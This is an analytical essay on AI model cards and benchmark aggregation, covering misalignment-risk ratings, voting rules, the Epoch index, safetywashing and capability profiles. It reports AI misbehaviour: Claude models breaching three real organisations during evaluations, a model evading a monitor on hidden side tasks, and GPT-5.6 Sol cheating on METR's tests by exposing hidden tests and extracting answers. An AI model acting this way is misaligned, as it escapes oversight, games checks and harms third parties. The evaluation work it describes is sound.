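Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. It rated the risk "very low" for Opus 5 in July 2026, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview, and "low" for Opus 5.5 in September. An auditor comparing the two ratings would naturally assume that the newer model had done worse in testing.

*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model's scores on Anthropic's main alignment test, an automated behavioural audit, were the best of any model to date. In this audit, an AI investigator puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios, and another AI model scores what it does.

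| Models | Card published | Misalignment risk | Automated behavioural audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 24 July | Very low | Anthropic's best to that date |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Low | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Low | Best to date |

Some other results did get worse. Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations it did worse on surveillance and influence operations, but better on biological weapons. As an agent without its usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested. These results concern people misusing the model, which is a different risk from the one the new rating covers, though an auditor might mistake them for the reason for that rating.

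The real explanation is in other documents. Anthropic had already raised the rating in August, in its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of all its models together. According to the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic did so because it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The card adds that Anthropic's arguments probably still supported a lower rating for the models in the August report.

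The disclosures probably include one that Anthropic made on 30 July, six days after publishing the Opus 5 card. Anthropic said Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

Events outside the cards' tables thus changed the rating, while a large change within the tables did not. On LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitoring system catching it, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. This result bears directly on the first claim in Anthropic's argument, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.

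Anthropic decided that the claim was about as strong as before, partly because it had moved to a better monitor. Mythos Preview had escaped detection by the older monitor in at most 15% of attempts. Mythos 5.1 escaped the newer one in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. Comparing each model with the monitor of its time is reasonable for judging how much danger Anthropic faces in practice, but less useful for judging how much better the models are getting at hiding things.

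The August argument has eight main claims, and the alignment tests directly support parts of only two. Others concern, for instance, Anthropic's monitoring or whether it has thought of the right threats. Anthropic phrases its claims in terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so anyone combining the claims must rely a good deal on judgement.

An auditor could not have worked out either rating from the tables, and would probably have ranked the two models in the wrong order. But Anthropic states the reason in the executive summary of the Fable 5.1 card, and the Opus 5.5 summary refers readers to the August report, so "hidden" is too strong a word. The July rating is harder to trace because its explanation fills about two pages of the Opus 5 card and takes many of its assumptions from the Fable 5 card and an earlier risk report.

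The change itself was defensible, because break-ins at real organisations are stronger evidence than a good score in a simulation, and they raise doubts about what the simulation covers. Anthropic has since added scenarios modelled on real incidents to its alignment tests. The new rating seems to reflect lower confidence in the company's evidence more than any difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

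### Judgement in place of tests

Mowshowitz had complained about this kind of reasoning several models earlier. He wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the formal tests were no longer good enough for readers to learn much from them, and that conclusions now rested on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions". He thought Anthropic was probably right to release the model, but he objected to the procedure. He argued that when a model passes every test for some property, either the developer should presume that it has the property or the tests weren't good enough.

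He meant the ability to automate AI research. Anthropic used to test its models on a set of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't be dangerous in this way. Opus 4.6 did too well for the tests to rule out the danger, and Anthropic went ahead after surveying its own employees.

By July, Opus 5 had passed the thresholds for top human performance on all but two of the tasks. Anthropic published six of the results for comparison with earlier models but said its decision didn't rely on them. It reached its conclusion mainly because staff had used Opus 5 extensively and didn't find it close to replacing researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic didn't run the old tests on Mythos 5.1.

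Anthropic has built a replacement, CoBench, which asks a model to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's engineers have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although employees thought Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggested that the lower score might be an artefact of the test, which may be right, since Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations. But when the new test and the staff's impressions disagreed, Anthropic gave more weight to the impressions.

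For its outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed an Anthropic employee, and ran three tests of its own. METR found that the model was still below expert level on the two tests that required the most judgement and open-ended reasoning, and the employee had a similar impression. From this, it concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR also used a source that it couldn't disclose.

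Months of daily use may be better evidence than a test that every recent model passes, and experienced users can notice problems that nobody thought to measure. But outsiders mostly can't inspect that experience the way they can inspect the tables. In the sections on automated research, the most detailed figures now matter least to the decision.

### Whether software can do the reading

One reply is that nobody needs to read 300 pages unaided. AI systems can search a card in seconds, and the agent that Wan and colleagues built for their transparency index found relevant material that human staff had missed. Such an agent might well have explained the two ratings, since the answer was one sentence in a public document.

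*AI Transparency Atlas* describes a more ambitious tool, which checks how complete a model's documentation is. For each item on a list, such as the model's resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards, the tool searches the web for relevant passages. Three language models label the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the tool uses the majority label. The items are weighted, and safety evaluation and critical risks account for 45% of the total. Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models for less than $3.

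Across the 50 models, developers lost 148 of 200 possible points for leaving out information on deceptive behaviour, 124 of 200 for hallucinations and 116 of 200 for child safety. Each topic was worth up to four points per model.

The individual scores warrant caution. Mamirov and colleagues refer to 23 subsections, but their table lists 36. They say they validated the tool by running it on many kinds of model, which shows that it works on varied documents but not that its labels match those of a careful human reader. xAI scored about 80% with this tool but 14 out of 100 on the 2025 transparency index. The two projects measure different things, so both scores could be fair, but a buyer who saw only one would get a misleading impression of how open xAI is.

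Like the transparency index, the tool measures disclosure rather than behaviour, so a company whose model often lies could get full marks for its reporting on deception if it documented the lying thoroughly.

Summaries are closer to what a busy auditor wants, but those written by language models can overstate what the original says. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when instructed to be accurate. Three overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

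Peters and Chin-Yee tested older models on research papers, so their percentages may not apply to current software summarising a system card. But the type of mistake they found would matter a great deal. Anthropic writes that its monitoring found no cases of Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperforming on evaluations. A summary might turn this into "Mythos 5.1 does not deliberately underperform", which is a much stronger claim, and an auditor would have to check the card to see the difference.

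Software that summarises a long document might also share the blind spots of the people and models that produced it. Anthropic includes a review by Claude in its alignment assessments, and Claude models do much of the testing and scoring too. The LessWrong review of the Opus 4.8 card warns that when evaluators come largely from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. An auditor who asked Claude to summarise the card would be adding another model from the same family. Using another company's model would be an easy way to reduce that risk, but that model would still have only the results Anthropic chose to publish.

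## Single scores and what they lose

An auditor who can't read every long model card could use an aggregate score instead. Any such score leaves out some information, and the formula determines which.

### The case for one number

People can compare two numbers at a glance, track them over several years and remember them, which they can't do with two 300-page documents. A school with a week to choose among ten models will probably rely on a ranking, whatever the experts recommend. A ranking with a published formula is better than one based on reputation or on whichever test a salesperson mentions.

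Combining results also reduces noise. The average of 100 independent, equally noisy tests has a tenth of the random error of one test, so a single lucky result or false alarm matters much less.

A single score may also lose less information than it seems to, because models that do well on one test of ability tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared 17 standard tests, or benchmarks, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests rank the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories, so a model's rank in coding is a fair guide to its rank in maths.

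Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single dimension accounts for about half of the variation in benchmark scores. Most of the rest looked like noise, except for a smaller, only borderline significant pattern that set Claude models apart. They did well at tasks such as operating a computer but worse at vision and maths.

One dimension may explain so much because models have a general ability that carries over to nearly every task, or because developers train many unrelated abilities separately to meet customer demand. Existing tests would give similar results either way. But if developers train each ability separately, a high overall score reveals little about tasks they neglected, and auditors most want to predict how a model will perform on unfamiliar tasks. The post slightly favours the separate-training explanation but calls the evidence for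 it weak.

### Four ways to combine three scores

Suppose an auditor compares three models by their percentage scores on maths, coding and refusal of harmful requests. Model A scores 95, 90 and 40, B scores 75, 75 and 72, and C scores 70, 80 and 70. In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are one model's scores on n tests, and m is the number of models.

| Method | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
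| Arithmetic mean | (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n | 75.0 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | 69.9 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Minimum | the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | 40 | 72 | 70 |
| Mean win rate | for each test, the number of models beaten / (m − 1); then the average over all n tests | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A ranks first by arithmetic mean but last by geometric mean and by minimum. It complies with 60% of the harmful requests in this test. The arithmetic mean weights points equally across tests, so A's leads over B of 20 points in maths and 15 in coding outweigh its deficit of 32 in refusal. The geometric mean depends on proportions, so going from 40 to 44 helps a model as much as going from 80 to 88, and a very low score pulls the mean down sharply. The minimum is the model's worst result, whatever its other scores are.

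The mean win rate uses only the order of the models on each test. Model A beats both rivals in maths and coding but neither in refusal, so its rate is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3. That rate would be the same if A refused no harmful requests at all.

An auditor could give refusal more weight, but a small change in the weight can change whether A or B scores higher. Equal weighting gives refusal 33.3% of the total, and A scores higher. If maths and coding share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A once refusal counts for more than about 35.4%. Two reasonable people could easily differ by about two percentage points without noticing that this changed the ranking.

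The units matter as well. If a model's refusal rate rises from 99% to 99.9%, it gives a tenth as many harmful answers, but its arithmetic mean over three tests rises by only 0.3 points. An improvement from 70% to 71% in maths would raise the mean slightly more. The minimum has a different weakness, because the hardest test usually determines it. If the maths test consisted of research problems and every model scored below 10%, a ranking by minimum score would depend only on maths, not on safety.

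### Adding two weak models

The comparison now includes two more models. D scores 60, 60 and 71, and E scores 61, 61 and 71. Both are well behind A and B in maths and coding, and neither would be a serious candidate.

A still beats every other model in maths and coding and none in refusal, so its mean win rate stays at 0.67. B beats both newcomers on all three tests. Its win rate is now 0.75 in maths, 0.5 in coding and 1 in refusal. That averages 0.75, which puts B ahead of A even though neither model's test scores have changed. A buyer choosing between the two would get a different answer depending on which other models the publisher included in the ranking.

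In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in real results. They used data from HELM, a test suite that recorded the accuracy, speed and output length of 23 language models on MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects. For each subject, they ranked 15 of the most accurate models by their average position on the three measures, which gives the same order as the mean win rate. In 44 of the 57 subjects, they found a case in which adding one more model reversed the order of two models already in the ranking. In high school world history, the added model was a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15 others. Adding it moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind versions of Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

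### Benchmarks as elections

The mean win rate treats each test as a voter who ranks the systems. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, had already taken this idea further by proposing eight voting rules for benchmarks. They applied several of them to GLUE and SuperGLUE, two leaderboards for language understanding. On GLUE, all of these rules produced the same winner as the arithmetic mean, but on SuperGLUE three produced a different one. Under some rules, the human baseline (people's score on the same tasks) rose by up to 13 places on GLUE.

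Rofin and colleagues also built up each leaderboard one system at a time and counted how often adding a system changed the order of two earlier ones. This never happened with the arithmetic mean, since a model's mean depends only on its own scores. It happened about eight times on average on GLUE with the Borda rule, which adds up positions as the mean win rate does. The arithmetic mean's stability depends on treating ten points on one test as worth ten on another. Voting rules don't need that assumption, but they ignore how far apart the systems' scores are.

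The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every voting rule has some defect of this kind. His theorem applies when there are at least two voters and three candidates. No method of turning the voters' rankings into one overall ranking can meet all five of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete and consistent order, so that if X is above Y and Y is above Z, X is above Z.
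- If every voter prefers X to Y, X finishes above Y.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two, not on where they put anyone else.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

For a benchmark, the metrics are the voters and the models are the candidates. The mean win rate breaks the condition about X and Y, which is why D and E could change the order of A and B. An alternative is majority voting on each pair, where the model that does better on more of the metrics wins. Other models can't affect the result for a pair, but the results may not form a consistent order. On the formal logic questions in MMLU, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Each model lost to one of the others, so there was no winner. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of three metrics and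 found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out the arithmetic mean, because it applies only to methods that use rankings alone, and the mean uses the scores themselves. Anyone prepared to state how many points in maths are worth one point in refusal can have a stable, consistent ranking. A plain average sets that number at one, although few people would be comfortable stating any such number for a safety test.

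### When majority voting works

Arrow required a method to cope with every possible combination of rankings, and real metrics don't produce every combination. Accuracy and speed, for example, tend to pull in predictable directions as models get larger. Gordienko and colleagues therefore looked for patterns in the rankings that would make majority voting reliable. They identify three, any one of which is enough for it to meet Arrow's other four conditions:

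- Single-peaked rankings: someone can arrange the models along a line, such as from small to large, so that each metric has one best model and its ranking falls steadily on either side. The number of metrics must be odd.
- Group-separable rankings: any selection of three or more models contains a group that each metric places entirely above or entirely below the rest. The number of metrics must again be odd.
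- Near-agreement: with three or more metrics, any two of them disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

They checked for these patterns in 83 sets of models and 42 combinations of metrics, making 3,486 cases, each covering all 57 subjects. In 46.5% of the cases, at least one pattern held in every subject. Single-peaked rankings were the most common pattern, at 40.9%, and near-agreement the least common, at 13.2%. Within individual subjects, majority voting produced a consistent order 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

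These figures make the method look better than it is, because four of the six metrics measured accuracy in slightly different ways and so tended to agree. When Gordienko and colleagues combined one accuracy metric with speed and length, the share of single-peaked rankings fell to about 40%, and majority voting gave a consistent order about 81% of the time. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, only four of 80 datasets fitted any of the patterns, although 40 still produced a consistent order. None of the six HELM metrics measured safety, so the results don't show how often the method would work if an auditor included safety.

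If majority voting doesn't produce a full ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model still beats all the others. If none does, the auditor can publish a shortlist, the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it. On OpenML, 21 of the 40 datasets without a consistent order had an outright winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 yielded a shortlist. Publishing a shortlist seems more honest than publishing a precise ranking that depends on an arbitrary rule.

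A consistent ranking can still be a bad basis for a decision. The rankings of A, B and C are group-separable, because A is above B and C in maths and coding and below both in refusal. Majority voting ranks them A, B, C, and adding D and E can't change that order. It meets Arrow's other four conditions for these three models, but it puts first the model that helps with most of the harmful requests, and would do so even if A helped with all of them.

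### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known single score for AI ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, avoids both averaging and voting. It uses item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The idea is that a student's chance of success depends on the gap between the student's ability and the difficulty of the test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as:

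expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is the number Epoch publishes, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope, α, is how sharply the expected score changes around that point. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that difficulty better, but it is less useful for comparing models far above or below it, since they would nearly all score close to 100% or 0%.

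Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available scores. The main advantage over an arithmetic mean is that Epoch can compare models that have no tests in common, as long as other models link them. For example, an early model may have taken only easy tests and a recent one only hard tests. If models released in between took some of each, Epoch can use their scores to estimate how much harder the recent model's tests are. An arithmetic mean becomes unfair when models have taken different tests, and useless when they all score near 100%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

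The scale is arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then reports every other model relative to those two, with an uncertainty range. A value of 155 means nothing by itself, but a reader can put it into the formula to get an expected score on each benchmark. This allows limited prediction, which a plain ranking doesn't.

Epoch AI acknowledges several weaknesses in its index. A specialised model can get a low value despite being excellent in its field. Values may shift when new results arrive, even for models with no new scores, as happened with Anthropic's own index. Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that makers of openly downloadable models do this more aggressively. Epoch also uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as how long the model reasons. That is sensible for estimating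 the most a model can do, but a customer who uses a cheaper setting should expect worse results.

Critics have also questioned the scale. Epoch states that a gain of ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that the size of each step comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, so equal steps on the scale needn't be equal steps in ability. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* challenges the use of any single scale to compare people with AI models. Some tests are trivial for humans and hard for models, so no single difficulty value fits both, and the post estimates four separate abilities instead. These objections barely weaken a claim that one model is more capable than another, but they matter much more when someone uses the index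 to argue that progress has doubled in speed.

The index doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. If A, B and C had taken Epoch's tests, A would very probably have the highest value, because its worst result wouldn't count.

### Whether a good score should make up for a bad one

Rofin and colleagues ask whether a system's strong results on some tasks should compensate for weak results on others. The arithmetic mean allows this without limit, the minimum doesn't allow it at all, and the geometric mean falls in between. With a refusal score of 40, A would need maths and coding scores that multiply to 10,125 to match B's geometric mean. This is impossible, because two perfect scores multiply to only 10,000. With a refusal score of 41, A could match B, but only with near-perfect scores in both subjects.

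Letting a high score offset a low one is sometimes reasonable. A model with a refusal score of 71 and excellent maths may well be a better choice than one with 72 and poor maths, especially if the one-point difference is within the margin of error. A low refusal score may also matter little in a system with good filters, or for a small group of vetted users. But the people who benefit from a model's coding are often not the people hurt by its harmful answers, and some harms can't be undone. An average offsets these losses against the gains as if one person experienced both and could weigh them.

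A common compromise is to set a minimum standard for safety and rank only the models that meet it. With a refusal threshold of 70, A is excluded and B beats C on the arithmetic mean. This makes the value judgement visible, since someone has to choose and defend the threshold. But it also means that a small difference in score can exclude a model. C scores exactly 70, and on a test of 200 requests the margin of error would be about six points, so C could easily have failed on a different sample.

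Good results can also offset bad ones within a single safety test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and finds that few weight failures by severity. If a test counts every request equally, refusing to write one more insulting joke offsets explaining how to produce a nerve agent. A threshold of 70 wouldn't detect this, because the score already combines the two results.

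A high refusal score isn't always good either, since a model that refuses everything gets 100% but is useless. Developers therefore also test for over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that models with better refusal scores tended to have worse over-refusal scores. Averaging the two would largely hide this pattern. A model that refuses everything would score 100 for refusing harmful requests and 0 for answering harmless ones, a model that refuses nothing would score 0 and 100, and both would average 50.

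### What ability reveals about safety

A more capable model might be safer because it understands instructions and social norms better, or more dangerous because it could do more harm if it misbehaved. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may reasonably get a worse safety assessment than GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, because GPT-2 couldn't help anyone design a weapon. The Epoch index includes two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and ExploitBench. A better result on either raises a model's index value, but a safety auditor might regard it as bad news.

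Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely models' results on safety benchmarks track their general capability. They collected results for 26 chat models on a dozen benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the weighting that captured the most variation between models, about 71% of the total. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' results on each safety benchmark, arranged so that higher always meant safer.

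| Benchmark | What a high score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly when the text settles the matter | 0.77 |
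| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes when the text is unclear | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were at least as closely tied to general ability as an ordinary capability test. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents gains in general ability as progress in safety. The list of safety tests also includes GPQA, which researchers had used to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

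A result that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit, whatever the cause. The objection is to counting the same improvement twice, once as ability and once as safety. The negative correlations are more worrying for anyone hoping to infer safety from a capability index, because the more capable models in this sample were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge may correlate with ability while scores on tests of a model's tendencies may not, but they advise measuring each case rather than relying on this distinction.

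The choice of formula can change the conclusion even when measuring a single property. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so answers given with 70% confidence should be correct about 70% of the time. Among the chat models, one measure of calibration, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.955 because it combines calibration with accuracy. A developer could use the Brier score to claim that its new model was better calibrated when it was mainly more accurate.

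The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, but more recent work both supports and complicates its main finding. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. Tests of ability mostly ranked the models similarly, but safety tests with the same label often didn't. Correlations among tests of refusal, of bias and of detecting unsafe content were frequently close to zero or negative. The results were similar when they analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately.

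BBQ accuracy, one of their examples, is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new commercial models, yet its rankings were closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. A typical question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly and answers without enough information. A higher score could therefore reflect less stereotyping or better reasoning.

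Safety may have several parts that don't rise and fall together, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are bad. That is still a serious problem for an overall safety score, because the ranking would depend heavily on which parts its creators included. The grading method matters too. Whether an AI model graded the answers predicted similar rankings better than whether two tests were presented as measuring the same thing.

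Tests of AI agents, which use tools and take actions on a user's behalf, disagree in much the same way. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three such benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But on R-Judge, which tests whether a model can identify unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions, Llama recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. A model can do well on AgentHarm by refusing to act or by being too incompetent to finish, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

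A more basic flaw in R-Judge's main score is that a program could outscore some models by always answering "unsafe". The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that it catches). Unsafe records make up 52.7% of the test, so the program would have a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, giving it an F1 of (2 × 0.527 × 1) / (0.527 + 1), or 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, would give the program 0.5, no better than guessing.

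Wang and colleagues also found that models with more academic knowledge tended to do better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). They ran each model only once per benchmark, and their data show that a small sample can mislead. The correlation between AgentHarm scores and the ability to recognise harmless records on R-Judge was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 across 18. The exact figures may not hold up, but these results give little support for using a capability index in place of a safety assessment.

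### Three time horizons for one model

A single number can also depend on a decision about what counts as success. METR summarises a model's ability, mostly on software tasks, as a time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheats, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids.

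With GPT-5.6 Sol, this rule had an enormous effect. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

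Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, so Sol's estimate is below Mythos Preview's under the usual rule and far above it if cheating counts as success. All the figures come from the same attempts at the same tasks.

Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved within the rules, but it may underestimate Sol, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the loopholes hadn't been there. Counting it as success measures how often the model satisfied the scoring software, though much of that success was illegitimate. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so this option is less neutral than it sounds. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Long tasks were already scarce, since only five of the 228 in METR's collection take 16 hours or more, according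 to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI provided and on the long-term trend in AI progress for its overall judgement that Sol isn't far beyond other leading models at software and research. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. Time horizons are also one of the 59 inputs to the Epoch index, so METR's choice of scoring rule can affect a model's index score too.

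The reason for the disagreement is more useful to an auditor than any of the three numbers. Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests it would face, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Someone deciding whether to let Sol work unsupervised on a company's code would learn more from those facts than from a time horizon of 11 or 71 hours.

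## Profiles, risk levels and layered summaries

If an auditor distrusts a single score, a developer can still spare them from reading 300 pages by publishing a dozen or so separate scores, assigning its model to a named category, or putting a page of conclusions in front of the full evidence.

Separate scores are useful for comparing models like A and B, whose order depended on the formula. A reader can see that A scored 40 for refusing harmful requests but did well in maths and coding, and so can identify its weakness without choosing a formula. Separate scores don't provide a ranking, but two buyers might reasonably rank the models differently anyway.

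### Choosing the dimensions of a profile

For a real model, somebody has to decide which abilities get their own score. One way is to group benchmarks on which the same models do well. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that these groups depend on which models are in the sample. Two earlier analyses of language models, months apart, had found different groups.

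Zhou and colleagues started instead from research on the abilities of people, animals and machines, and left out abilities that reveal little about software, such as processing speed. Their profile has 18 dimensions. Eleven are cognitive, including attention, logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. The other two are atypicality, meaning how unlikely a question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. These two matter because a model may pass a hard question it has memorised, or fail a long series of easy ones through a single slip.

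Two dimensions are worth separating if a question could require a lot of one and little of the other. Most pairs in the study had low or moderate correlations, which suggests that such questions exist. Two pairs, both involving the ability to form new concepts, had correlations above 0.8. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the dimensions predicted success about as well as the full set, which suggests that a useful profile could fit on one page.

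Agents have to be scored on different dimensions because they can go wrong at any point in a long task. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) scores an agent on five criteria, using the complete record of its observations and actions. The paper keeps the five scores separate because two agents can complete the same number of tasks but fail on different kinds of work. It also cautions that a low score is not necessarily a fault, since a program that only summarises text has little use for some of the abilities. An auditor therefore has to compare an agent's profile with the job it is meant to do.

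### Rating tasks and models on the same scale

Zhou and colleagues make that comparison possible by rating questions as well as models. Each dimension has a rubric that describes levels of demand from 0 to "5 or above" and gives three example questions for each. One question might concern Sally, who leaves a marble in a basket and doesn't see Anne move it to a box. Predicting that Sally will look in the basket may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for working with numbers.

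GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. As a check, five people rated a sample and then agreed on a level for each question. The rank correlation between their agreed levels and GPT-4o's ratings ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across dimensions.

Zhou and colleagues then run a model on the questions. To measure its knowledge of natural science, for example, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for natural science. They plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for natural science, so it should correctly answer about half of the questions at that level, and more of the easier ones.

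This number is steadier than an average. Llama answered 62% of those natural science questions correctly. If the test included hundreds of extra copies of the hardest ones, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3. Unlike a value in the Epoch index, the ability score also wouldn't change when other models' results were added.

An auditor can then compare a model's abilities with a task's demands. In an example from the paper, a model scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second ability and the model has only 2. An auditor who compared only the averages would expect it to succeed, because the model's mean ability is 2.25 and the task's mean demand is 1.25.

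### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues tested prediction with a more powerful method than this comparison. For each of 15 models, they trained a classifier to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They added a rating for how hard the answer was to guess. They compared this classifier with one based on numerical summaries of the question's wording, and with a language model they trained to make the same predictions.

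The classifier's score, called AUROC, is the probability that it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Predicting from a model's average accuracy alone also scores 0.5, because every question gets the same prediction. The figures below are averages weighted towards the more accurate models.

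| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Summaries of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The ratings had no advantage over the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they did better on unfamiliar ones. Their probability estimates were also more accurate. On new benchmarks, predicted and actual success rates differed by about four percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the language model.

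Auditors usually care most about unfamiliar tasks, where the results were weakest for the models most like today's. AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks for OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, but only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o, which doesn't. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of very hard ones, so a better set of questions might close much of the difference, though this hasn't been tested.

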